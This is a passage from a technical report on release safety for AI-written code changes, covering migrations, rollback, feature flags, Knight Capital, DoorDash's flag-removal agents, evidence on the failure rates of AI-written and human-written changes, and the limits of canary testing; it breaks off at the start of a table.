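Rollback restores the earlier version of a program, but that version also needs data in a form it can use. Most services keep their data in database tables. A customer table, for example, might have columns for name and address. A migration is a change to this structure.

Suppose the shop stores each address as one line of text, and an agent writes code that stores street, city and postcode in separate columns. The agent could easily put the new code and the deletion of the old column into one change, which might pass every test. If the new code then failed in production, rolling back would restore a version that reads from the deleted column. Turning off a flag would cause the same problem, because the old code path also needs that column.

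The usual solution is to expand the database first and contract it later. For the shop, the steps are:

1. Add the three new columns. The old code ignores them.
2. Release code that writes each address in both forms but still reads the old column.
3. Copy the existing addresses into the new columns.
4. Release code that reads the new columns and continues to write both forms.
5. After a waiting period, stop using the old column, and then delete it.

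Until step 5, the team can return to the previous version without losing an address, because the old column stays complete. Hilton describes a shorter form for a change that only adds to the database. The team first releases a version that behaves like the current one but can also work with the new structure. It changes the database next, and then releases the version with the new feature. The team can roll back either version without changing the database.

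Deleting a database column can be dangerous even when no code mentions it. GitLab's program reads the structure of each table when it starts and keeps it in memory, so machines already running keep using the old structure after the column is gone. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* therefore spreads a deletion over three releases. The first adds an instruction to ignore the column, the second deletes the column, and the third removes the instruction.

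Every migration in GitLab's guide comes with a reverse operation, but reversing a column's deletion only recreates the column, without its data. The shop would need a copy to restore the data, and a backup from before the deletion would lack every address saved since.

GitLab runs its riskier migrations separately from its deployments so that it can choose when to give up the ability to roll back. Release managers start these migrations by hand, aiming for once a day, and hold them back when they want to be able to return to the old version. Once one of these migrations has run, GitLab can't roll back to any package from before it. The restriction applies to every change in those packages, even those unrelated to the database.

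GitLab's proposal cites a production incident in which an unrelated migration had made rollback impossible. The company examined about 1,274 security fixes and found that 16, or 1.3 percent, included such migrations. It now blocks them in security fixes unless one of three authorised groups approves. If the same share applied at a company with 500 merges a day, about six changes a day would contain one. So besides checking whether a change can be rolled back, reviewers also need to check whether it would prevent other changes from being rolled back.

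### Data in a new format

A release can block its own rollback even if it doesn't change the structure of the database. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says that the most common obstacle to rollback at Amazon was a change in how programs store data or communicate. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them, so rollback becomes unsafe as soon as the first compressed file is saved.

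Amazon splits such a change into two deployments. In the article's example, a service is changing the format in which it stores data from XML to JSON. The first deployment, "Prepare", enables every server to read both formats while still writing XML. The second, "Activate", makes them write JSON. If Activate goes wrong, the servers return to the Prepare version, which can read everything written in the meantime.

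The method works only if every server has the Prepare version before Activate begins. Many deployment tools report success when a minimum number of servers have updated, so AWS recommends checking each one. After Activate, the team can't roll back directly to the original version, because that version reads only XML. Amazon usually waits a few days between the two deployments to be sure it won't need the original. The servers must still be able to read XML until somebody has rewritten all the old data in the new format.

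Some of these changes look harmless in the code. For example, servers may send each other a signal every five seconds to confirm that they are still working, and close the connection if a signal is late. A developer changes the interval to ten seconds by editing one number. During the deployment, servers running the old version receive signals too late from those running the new version and close connections. A rollback causes the same failures because it also passes through a mix of versions. Here, too, the team can first make every server tolerate ten seconds without a signal, and then change the sending interval.

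AWS says such problems are hard to find by reading code, so Amazon tests for them. In a test environment, engineers install the new version on half the servers, then on all of them, and then roll it back in the same way, with requests arriving throughout. The environment has to resemble production closely. One test missed a fault because each service had only one server, so two versions never ran together. Another missed a fault because engineers had updated all the servers at once to save time.

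This kind of test suits agent-authored changes well because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a number matters, and a pipeline can run it on every change. But it requires a second environment and enough time for every routine job to run at least once, which limits how many changes a team can test separately.

### Apps on users' phones

A company can replace the software on its own servers, but Chen and colleagues write that rolling back an installed app is impossible on Android and iOS. The developer can pause the rollout, which protects people who have not yet updated. Everyone else keeps the faulty version until they install a corrected one, which some never do.

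Google's engineers recommend shipping new app code with its flag off and then turning the flag on for a growing share of users. If something goes wrong, they reduce the share to zero. This takes effect more slowly than on a server, because phones fetch new settings only from time to time, when battery and connection allow. Measurements can take several hours to return to normal after a correction.

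A setting can also damage an app so badly that a later setting can't repair it. In a case Chen and colleagues describe, a Google engineer changed four characters in a configuration file. The change passed automated tests, but a build error sent it to old versions of the app that couldn't handle it. Those versions crashed at startup when they read their stored copy of the file, before they could download a corrected one. Google had to ask users in a notification to update the app by hand. Chen and colleagues recommend that an app test a new configuration before storing it, and be able to discard a stored copy without the user's help.

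### When other changes depend on the faulty one

The longer a change has been merged, the harder it is to undo by any method. At 500 merges a day, a fault found after 90 days has been followed by 45,000 other merges. In the Outlook and Teams outage that Woodruff describes, the bug had been in production for more than three months.

Rolling back to the last version without the fault would remove all 45,000 changes, including security fixes and three months of features. The old version probably also couldn't read some of the data written since. GitLab already treats the loss of several hundred changes as a reason to reserve rollback for serious incidents.

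A revert removes only the faulty change, but later changes may rely on it. In the simplest case, somebody has since edited the same lines, and the version-control system detects the conflict and leaves a person or an agent to resolve it. If a later change calls a function that the revert deletes, the program may fail to build, which is also easy to notice. The worst case is a later change that relies on the behaviour being reverted without referring directly to the code that produces it. The program then still builds and may pass its tests, but the revert breaks something else in production.

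The chance of a clean revert can fall quickly as later changes are merged. Suppose a codebase receives 500 merges a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of depending on the faulty change, independently of the others. The probability that none does is roughly 95 percent after one day (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) and 1 percent after 90 days (0.9999⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰). If the chance per merge is 1 in 100,000 instead, the probability after 90 days is 64 percent. The chance per merge is probably near the lower rate for a change to a rarely visited settings page, and far above both rates for a change to a library that every service uses.

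Teams can delay this entanglement. Hilton suggests assuming that any service may be rolled back by one version. If a feature first appears in version r+1 of a service, other services should wait until that service reaches r+2 before using the feature. A team that releases weekly can then still roll back by a week. GitLab builds a new package about every hour, so at that pace the rule protects only about an hour.

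A flag can remain useful for much longer than a rollback, since turning it off leaves later merges in place. But the old code path must still exist and work with those later changes. If nobody has run it for three months, turning off the flag amounts to releasing untested code to every user at once. The team can instead reduce the percentage of users with the flag on in steps, comparing users on the old and new code as it would in a canary release.

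Fixing forward is often the only realistic choice for an old fault in heavily used code, despite Hilton's warning against it. The fault may be easier to find than to repair. Neither a fix nor a rollback undoes effects outside the software, such as payments made and messages sent, so these need separate correction.

### What flags cost

Feature flags can help a team undo changes, but putting every change behind a flag makes the program harder to test. Each independent flag adds a second path through the program and doubles the number of possible combinations of settings. Twenty such flags have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and testing them all at one minute each would take about two years.

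Most flags don't interact, so a team can concentrate on the combinations that are likely to, but it is hard to be sure which those are. Gradual exposure is a weak check on them. Suppose two new features each work alone but fail together. If each is turned on for 5 percent of customers, chosen independently, only 1 in 400 customers has both. At 1 percent each, it is 1 in 10,000. Both rollouts can look healthy in their early stages, because the failures grow with the product of the two percentages. Once the failures become visible, turning off either flag stops them, but neither team has an obvious reason to suspect its own change.

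Old flags cause a different problem. Once a feature has reached everyone, its flag is no longer needed unless the team wants it as a kill switch, but it often stays in the code. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) cites earlier research in which about a quarter of flags in open-source projects lasted more than eight years. DoorDash, the delivery company where Chandratre and Datar work, has more than 56,000 flags and adds about 2,300 a month. If somebody turns on a forgotten flag, the code behind it still runs, and changes elsewhere in the program may have made that code dangerous.

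### Knight Capital

The best-known loss from an old flag happened at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, on August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation, gives the details.

Knight had a program that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges, often split into smaller orders. Knight stopped using one of its functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

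In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange planned to start on August 1. The new code was to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused its flag, so an order marked "yes" would now activate the new function instead. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

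Knight had thus used a form of staged rollout. But the stages came before the exchange's programme began, so Knight had little chance to see how the servers would handle live orders with the flag. When those orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

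The market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system at Knight had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

While the orders were still going out, Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. The earlier version they restored was safe only as long as nobody used the flag, and the rollback did not turn the flag off because it was in the incoming orders. Those orders then activated Power Peg on the seven servers too, and the losses grew.

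Knight also lacked controls that could have limited the damage whatever its cause. The program that sent the orders did not compare them with the orders it had received, and no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could stop it. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Ordinary precautions would have helped, such as deleting Power Peg in 2003, giving the new function a new flag, or checking all eight servers. The same precautions apply to AI-written code. An agent looking for a flag to reuse could make Knight's mistake as easily as a person could, and agents that create many more flags will leave more dead code if nobody removes it.

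### Agents that remove old flags

Agents can also remove flags. At DoorDash, deleting a flag means finding every place where the code uses it, keeping the branch that customers now receive, and removing the other branch and its tests. Chandratre and Datar cite internal estimates that this takes one to two hours per flag. In May 2026, DoorDash had 1,659 flags that it classed as stale, chiefly because nobody had modified them for 90 days.

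Older tools remove feature flags by searching code for fixed patterns. They don't suit DoorDash's code, where a flag's name, the function that looks it up and the code that depends on it are usually in different files. The company built a two-phase system of AI agents instead.

In the first phase, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 collects the requests to remove flags, looks up each flag's current setting in production and lists the files that use it. It then proposes which value to make permanent. The code alone isn't enough to determine the right value. If a company has abandoned a feature, its flag is at 0 percent and the old branch must stay. A tool that assumed the rollout was complete would turn the feature on for everyone. An engineer confirms the value for each flag before anything changes.

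In the second phase, a separate agent running the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 removes each flag. Up to four agents work on a repository at once, each in its own copy of the code. In early experiments without separate copies, agents edited the same files and produced corrupted changes. Each agent has an hour to edit the code, build it and run the tests, which must cover at least 95 percent of the changed lines. It then opens a pull request for the flag's owner.

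Chandratre and Datar evaluated the 50 most recent flag removals as of April 14, 2026. Engineers accepted 31 without changes and 14 after minor revisions, most often because the tests covered too few lines. The other 5 needed substantial work. The system succeeded with all 6 simple flags, 17 of 18 medium ones and 22 of 26 complex ones. In the failures, the agent had removed most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a long chain of functions. An average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79. At that price, trying each stale flag once would cost about $8,000. The company estimates that the same work would take engineers at least 1,659 hours.

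Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs from the 50 removals. This is encouraging but weak evidence about rare faults, since a method that caused a bug in 1 of every 20 removals would still have about an 8 percent chance of causing none in 50. They ran each removal once, at one company and in one programming language, and do not say how long they watched for later problems. The estimate of manual effort comes from engineers' experience, not measurement.

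After a flag is removed, the team can no longer use it to turn off a faulty change and must revert the removal, roll back or fix forward. Under DoorDash's 90-day threshold, a flag may become a candidate for deletion at about the time a slow-developing fault comes to light. An exclusion list keeps selected flags out of the clean-up, so the company can use it to protect permanent kill switches. Chandratre and Datar propose letting the system skip the engineer's confirmation in clear cases, such as an on/off flag that is fully rolled out and whose default in the code matches its value in production. The agent is unlikely to keep the wrong branch in those cases, but the company might still need the other branch even after a full rollout.

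## Whether AI-written changes fail more often after merge

Release controls have more to catch if a larger share of merged changes is faulty. To a first approximation,

faulty changes that reach all users = changes merged × share that are faulty × share of faults that the controls miss.

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, 4 percent of them are faulty, and its controls miss a tenth of the faults. The controls stop 36 faulty changes and let 4 through. If all the changes were AI-written and three times as likely to be faulty, the same controls would stop 108 and let 12 through.

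Researchers disagree about whether the share of code changes that are faulty has risen. Surveys and records from companies mostly point to more failures. Studies of public code repositories find that AI agents' changes cause about as much trouble as people's, and sometimes less.

### Evidence of more failures

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report by Google Cloud's research group DORA, found that people who used AI more reported faster and more frequent releases, but also more instability. The report draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses from June and July 2025. DORA scored each person's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It scored instability by the change failure rate (here the share of deployments that need immediate repair or rollback) and the rework rate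 (the share of deployments that a team makes only because of an incident in production).

DORA's 2024 survey linked each 25 percent increase in AI adoption to 7.2 percent more instability and 1.5 percent less throughput. In 2025, adoption was linked to higher throughput but still to more instability. DORA now gives its estimates in standard deviations, none larger than about 0.2. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the numbers are relative, so an operator can't convert them into extra failures per hundred deployments.

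The survey compares different people at one moment, so it can't establish that AI caused the instability. Teams under pressure to release quickly might both use more AI and have more failures. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a greater volume of changes, together with weak tests and slow feedback. A greater volume alone would not raise the failure rate, which is a proportion, so this explanation requires checks to work less well as the number of changes grows. Google Cloud sells AI coding tools. GitHub and GitLab, which sell AI assistants and release tools, collaborated on the research, according to a talk with the same title as the report (Kim and Harvey, 2025).

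In May 2026, DORA published a report on the financial return from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes it as a warning that AI without good engineering practice multiplies a company's existing problems, much as DORA had argued in 2025. The *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* from DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, found that change failure rates had become more volatile, with many companies moving 3 percentage points up or down against an industry benchmark of 4 percent. For a company at the benchmark, such a move would mean 1 or 7 failures in 100 changes instead of 4. DX says that AI amplified these swings but did not create them.

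For New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology managers and executives whose organisations use AI to write software. Seventy-eight percent said production incidents had increased over the past year, and 86 percent said senior staff spent more time fixing code. Yet 94 percent rated AI-generated code higher than human-written code at review. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, concludes that AI code looks better in review but performs worse in production.

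The survey can't support the second half of that conclusion, because it has no failure rate for human-written code. About 82 percent of respondents said AI produced more than half of their weekly code. In such a company, most failures would involve AI-written code even if it were as reliable as human-written code. Incidents could also rise because the company releases more. The survey is better evidence that review has become lighter, since 62 percent said their teams often or always ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line.

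The *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) from Faros, which sells engineering analytics, uses two years of records from its customers' systems, covering 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption. Incidents per merged pull request rose 242.7 percent, monthly incidents rose 57.9 percent, and bugs per pull request rose 28.7 percent. Merges without any review, by a person or an agent, rose 31.3 percent. That is a relative increase, so if 10 merges in 100 had no review in the low-adoption quarters, about 13 would have none in the high-adoption quarters.

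The first of these figures, which Faros describes as a more than threefold increase in the probability of an incident, is hard to reconcile with the others. Each developer merged 16.2 percent more pull requests, so if the number of developers stayed the same, a 57.9 percent rise in incidents would raise incidents per pull request by only about 36 percent (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36).

Part of the gap may come from averaging the teams' percentage changes. Suppose two teams each merge 1,000 pull requests in both periods. One goes from 1 incident to 8, up 700 percent, and the other goes from 20 to 18, down 10 percent. The average change is an increase of 345 percent, but total incidents rise only 24 percent, from 21 to 26. The measures may also cover different companies, since Faros included any measure with data from at least six. The tripling is therefore weak evidence about the risk of an individual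 change.

Pull requests also grew by 51.3 percent in lines of code. Bugs per pull request rose by only 28.7 percent, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15 percent (1.287 ÷ 1.513 = 0.85). Faros leaves to a later edition the question of whether size explains the deterioration. For release controls, the total risk of each change matters more than the risk per line, because a change passes or fails a canary as a whole. But if size is the main cause, a team could reduce the risk by having agents split their work into smaller changes, as Faros recommends.

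Two further problems limit what the Faros data can show about agents. AI adoption rose over time, so comparing low and high adoption largely means comparing earlier and later quarters, and anything else that changed in those two years affects the result. Faros also did not trace incidents to particular AI-written changes. Agents opened fewer than 1 percent of the pull requests on their own, although people submitted many more containing agent-written code.

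Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering practice helps. DORA concludes that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros found the same deterioration in companies with mature testing and release practices as in other companies, and argues that surveys miss it because developers feel more productive. If Faros is right, a team can't assume that its existing controls will handle the extra faults.

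CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, studied 470 open-source pull requests and found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites this result. New Relic cites the same report for a claim about "critical runtime issues", but an issue in a pull request is not a failure in production, because the team may fix it before the merge or it may never affect a user.

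### Evidence of parity or better

Public repositories allow a more direct comparison, because many agents label their pull requests or commits. (A commit is a saved set of edits, and one pull request may contain several.) Academic researchers used these labels in four 2026 studies, but three of the studies draw on the same collection of agents' pull requests, AIDev, so they are not fully independent.

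Ferdous and colleagues looked for breaking changes, which are edits that can stop other code from using the part of a program they alter, such as removing a function or adding a required input. They wrote a tool that compares the structure of Python code before and after an edit, and ran it on 60,324 edited files from about 4,800 agent and 1,000 human pull requests. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 94 detections by hand and agreed with about 95 percent of them.

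The tool found a potential breaking change in 3.45 percent of the files that agents edited and 7.40 percent of those that people edited. The result depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
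| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer when building code than when maintaining it. Performance work, which they count as building, doesn't fit this pattern.

A team's mix of work could therefore reverse the overall result. If a team did only new features and refactoring, and these rates applied, its agents would break more than its people once refactoring exceeded about two-thirds of the work. Reviewers might also check refactoring less carefully, since it isn't supposed to change anything for users.

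A potential breaking change may not cause an outage, because developers make many such changes deliberately and update the affected code at the same time. The tool also can't detect a fault that leaves the structure intact, such as the online shop's apostrophe fault.

Reverts are closer to failure, because somebody decided to take the change back. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents and compared agents' commits with human commits in the same projects. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests from five agents for 90 days. Most of the agents did about as well as people or better:

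| Study | Agent | Agent's changes reverted | People's changes reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Kraishan | Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% |
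| Kraishan | Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |

People reverted Claude Code's commits 32 percent less often than human ones and OpenHands' commits 34 percent more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands' rate was higher because people use it more in new projects, where experimental commits are common. In Kraishan's study, only the results for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain.

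Kraishan's revert rate for human-written changes is between 7 and 13 times the rates that Khosravani and Mockus found, which shows how much the rate depends on the method. Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched its commit messages from the next 90 days for signs of a revert. This appears to count reverts of other people's changes to the same file, so a frequently changed file would have a high rate however good the original change was. It is therefore safer to compare rates within each study than across studies.

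An average for all five agents in Kraishan's study would be misleading because Codex supplied three-quarters of their changes. The combined revert rate is about 7.7 percent, well below the human rate, but without Codex it is about 13 percent. Codex's low rate may partly reflect where people used it. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents were also used, but fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories.

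Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to the same file per 100 lines the pull request changed. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. This tenfold difference comes almost entirely from the size of the pull requests, which had a median of 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. Multiplying the medians gives about 2.5 later commits per pull request for Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

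Other researchers have tried to trace bugs to the changes that introduced them. The usual method, called SZZ, finds commits whose messages mention a fix, then traces the lines each fix altered back to the earlier commits they came from. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, applied it to 2,275 merged agent pull requests and the same number of human ones from popular Python projects. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. Agents introduced bugs less often than humans in all four, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where its size was negligible.

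Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher version of this method on a much larger scale. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. If agents wrote 30 percent of a project's commits and were as likely as people to introduce bugs, they should have made about 30 percent of those previous commits. The actual share was a third of the expected share for Claude Code, 38 percent of it for OpenHands and 56 percent for Aider.

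This result may make the agents look better than they are because it counts only fixes by people. Developers who find a fault in an agent's code may well ask the agent to fix it, and that fix would not count. Bug fixing was a large part of these agents' work, with 55.4 percent of Claude Code's commits mentioning a fix, compared with 41.8 percent of human commits in the same projects.

At least one large study of public code conflicts with Kraishan's conclusion that agents' code needs no more follow-up work than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe work by Popescu and colleagues on about 110,000 pull requests, in which projects kept less of the agents' code than of people's and rewrote it more often. Rewriting doesn't always mean that the code was faulty.

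### Why both sets of findings can hold

The open-source studies count only merged changes. In Kraishan's sample, projects merged 76 percent of human pull requests, 83 percent of Codex's, 54 percent of Devin's and 43 percent of Copilot's. If maintainers hold every change to the same standard, the changes they accept will be of similar quality even when one author submits many more bad ones. Similar failure rates after merge may therefore mean that review is filtering out bad changes, and they are a poor guide to what happens when a team stops reviewing.

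Evidence on unreviewed changes is scarce. In Vercel's experiment with unreviewed merges, the share of reverts stayed below three times the usual rate, but it could still have doubled. An agent had selected the changes as low-risk, so the result doesn't apply to everything an agent writes.

Open-source projects and company services also fail in different ways. Many public repositories contain libraries, which run only when other programs use them, and a repository normally has no record of the outages its code causes elsewhere. A company's incident log includes problems such as overloaded databases and incompatibilities between services. New Relic's respondents named integration failures between systems as the most common production problem with AI-written code, and such failures might not appear in a repository's history.

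Reverts are a weak measure of harm in either setting. Developers revert harmless changes when plans change, and they often handle harmful ones by turning off a flag or merging a fix. If an agent can write that fix in minutes, a team has less reason to revert, so the revert rate could fall while the number of faults stays the same. Revert counts also don't reflect how many users each fault affected.

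The kind of work people give to agents also affects comparisons of failure rates. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45 percent of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21 percent of its direct commits, while fixes made up 27 percent of the pull requests and 46 percent of the commits. So the mix of work attributed to Devin depends on whether a researcher counts pull requests or direct commits. People may also give agents the easier tasks, in which case equal failure rates would mean that agents do worse than people on tasks of equal difficulty.

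Some of the "human" changes in these comparisons probably came from agents. Many coding agents work under the developer's name and leave no label. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits in one snapshot of public code, but searching only for its dedicated account would have found 3.3 percent of them. Counting unlabelled agent work as human makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

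A company can have more incidents without a higher failure rate if it makes more changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes this kind of growth. If a company doubles its changes from 1,000 to 2,000 a month and 4 percent still fail, its failures rise from 40 to 80. New Relic's managers would then be right to report more incidents, and so would a researcher who compared individual changes and found no difference in how often they failed.

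For reviewed changes, an operator can reasonably start by assuming that an agent's change is about as likely to fail as a colleague's, and adjust for the agent and the task. This assumption is less secure for late 2026 than for the period studied. The pull requests Kraishan studied date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting theirs in November 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, but people also give them larger tasks and check less of their work. A company can get a more current answer by labelling its own agent-authored changes and recording which change caused each incident.

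### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages in its online shop. According to the newspaper, an internal briefing note listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors. Amazon disputed this in a published correction, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code.

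By Amazon's account, the outages are not evidence that agent-authored changes fail more often. The two accounts may differ partly because "AI-assisted" covers more than AI-written code. If an engineer makes a change by hand on an AI tool's bad advice, the change is AI-assisted, but a study of agents' code would count it as human-written. An incident log that doesn't separate these cases can't be used to determine how reliable AI-written code is.

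Amazon's outages alone could not have shown whether AI makes changes more likely to fail. If most changes at a company are AI-assisted, most of the changes that fail will be too, even if AI has no effect on the failure rate. Amazon would also need to know how many AI-assisted changes caused no trouble and how often changes made without AI failed over the same period.

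## What happens to canaries when the number of changes multiplies

A team that merges three times as many changes has to judge three times as many, even if agent-authored changes are as reliable as a colleague's. How many it can judge depends on how many canaries a service can run in a day, and Google strongly advises running only one at a time.

Google gives two reasons. Engineers find it hard to keep track of several canaries at once, especially in an emergency, when they need to understand the system's state quickly. Overlapping canaries can also contaminate each other's measurements. Suppose the online shop from earlier tests two new versions at the same time, each on 5 percent of its traffic, and compares each with all the other machines. Version A fails 20 percent of its requests. Version B fails 1 percent, ten times the normal rate of 0.1 percent. But B's control includes the machines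 running A, so the control's average failure rate is about 1.1 percent, and B looks healthy.

The team can leave A's machines out of B's control group, but if the two versions share a database, A's slow queries can still push B's response times over a fixed limit.

Canaries that run side by side also have to share the same traffic. The shop needs about 10,000 canary requests to detect that a version has doubled the normal failure rate. If the team sends at most 5 percent of traffic to unproven code, it has about 167,000 canary requests a day, enough for 16 such tests. It would complete about the same number whether it ran them one after another or five at a time on 1 percent each.

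Feature flags make overlapping tests easier to separate. A machine normally runs one version of a program, but a user can have any combination of flags. If the shop chooses users for each flag independently, the same share of users have flag A on whether flag B is on or off, so A's errors largely cancel out when the shop compares the two B groups. The drawback is that more users are exposed to unproven changes. If ten flags are each on for 5 percent of users, about 40 percent of users have at least one unproven change.

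### Changes that travel in batches

Suppose each canary on a service takes an hour, so the service can run 24 a day. If the team merges 192 changes a day, each canary has to test a batch of 8. If 1 percent of changes are bad, independently of each other, the chance that a batch contains at least one bad change is

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7 percent.

If agents triple the number of merges to 576, each batch contains 24 changes, and the chance becomes

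1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21.4 percent.

The changes are as reliable as before, but the number of failed batches rises from about two a day to five.

A failed batch also delays the good changes in it. At 192 merges a day, about 13 good changes share a batch with a bad one, and at 576 merges a day, about 118 do. Tripling the merges delays nine times as many good changes, because there are three times as many of them and each is about three times as likely to be in a failed batch.

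The team could keep its batches at 8 changes by cutting each canary to 20 minutes, which allows 72 a day, but a shorter canary catches only larger faults. At 5 percent of the shop's traffic, a canary gets about 6,900 requests in an hour, with 7 normal failures, and 2,300 in 20 minutes, with 2 or 3. If the team sets its limits so that about one healthy version in 400 fails the canary by chance, an hour-long canary has an even chance of catching a fault that raises the failure rate to 2.3 times normal. A 20-minute canary has the same chance only if the fault raises the rate to 3.3 times normal. Some services can't use canaries this short. Google says a canary must last at least as long as one unit of work, and encoding a video can take much longer than answering a web request.

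Canaries that run back to back also expose some users to unproven code at every hour of the day. Google's rule for doing this safely is to keep the canary's share of traffic no larger than the gap between the service's actual availability and its target. A service that achieves 99.95 percent against a target of 99.9 percent can send 0.05 percent of its traffic to the canary and still meet the target even if every canary request fails. At the shop's traffic, however, such a canary would receive only 69 requests an hour and need six days to collect 10,000.

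The later stages of a rollout can limit how often a service releases more than the canary does. According to paddo, Vercel exposes a change to 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent of users, and each stage lasts six hours. If each stage can hold only one release at a time, a service on that schedule can start four releases a day. With 576 merges a day, each release would contain 144 changes, and 76 percent of releases would include a bad change.

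### Finding the bad change in a failed batch

When a batch fails, engineers can start with the error messages. A message that names a function may lead straight to the change that edited it. Otherwise, they can use bisection, repeatedly halving the list of suspect changes.

Changes merge in order, so for a batch of eight the team first runs a canary of the version with only the first four. If that version fails, the bad change is among those four, and the next canary tests the first two. If it passes, the bad change is among the last four, and the next canary tests the first six. Finding one bad change takes three canaries in a batch of eight and four or five in a batch of 24. The team then reverts that change and retests the good changes that came after it.

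This search takes canary time that new changes also need. At 192 merges a day, two failed batches need about six hours of searching, but the first tests fill all 24 hours. The team can free up time by using larger batches. With 16 changes in each, the first tests take 12 hours and the searches about 7, which leaves about 5 to retest good changes. At 576 merges a day in batches of 24, the searches alone would take 24 hours.

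At that volume, larger batches can't guarantee that the team finds every bad change, because each canary only passes or fails. Twenty-four canaries can distinguish at most 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possibilities. There are about 49 trillion ways for 6 of 576 changes to be bad, so in the worst case the team needs at least 46 canaries to identify them, however it batches the changes. With 2 bad changes among 192 merges, there are only 18,336 possibilities, and 24 canaries can be enough.

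A team that merges 576 changes a day into such a service therefore needs more evidence than pass or fail results. Measurements broken down by feature flag would help. So would searching for the fault in a test environment, where the team can run every version at once without involving users. But the fault has already got through that environment once, so someone, perhaps an agent, first has to work out from the production errors how to reproduce it.

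Bisection also depends on reliable canary results. Suppose a canary catches a particular fault only nine times in ten. Each time it misses the fault, the search moves to the wrong half of the batch. A search among 8 changes then finds the right one about 86 percent of the time, and a search among 24 a little under 80 percent. Larger batches are also more likely to contain several bad changes. With 24 changes in a batch, about one failed batch in nine has more than one bad change. In those cases, the next canary fails even after the team has removed the first.

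Some harm has no single cause. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Tyson Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, describes an incident on June 24, 2026, when podcast episodes that normally appeared within minutes took hours. He calls the causes ordinary: a scheduled batch job was competing with new episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had increased the work each episode required, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10 percent.

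Two changes that are each safe alone can overload a system together. Suppose a system normally uses 85 percent of its capacity. A change that adds 10 percent to the work would raise this to 93.5 percent, while a bug that removes 10 percent of the capacity would instead raise it to 94.4 percent. Together they raise demand to 104 percent of capacity, and a queue starts to grow. A canary for either change alone could pass correctly, and bisection would identify whichever came second as the cause.

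### More canaries, more false alarms

If a canary wrongly fails a healthy version 2 percent of the time, 24 canaries a day produce about one false alarm every two days, and a thousand produce 20 a day. An operator that runs more canaries therefore has to make each one more accurate to keep the number of false alarms constant.

Smaller batches add to the problem. The table shows three ways to test 576 changes a day, assuming that 1 percent of the changes are bad, canaries catch every bad batch, and 2 percent of healthy batches fail by chance.

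| Changes per canary | Canaries a day | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
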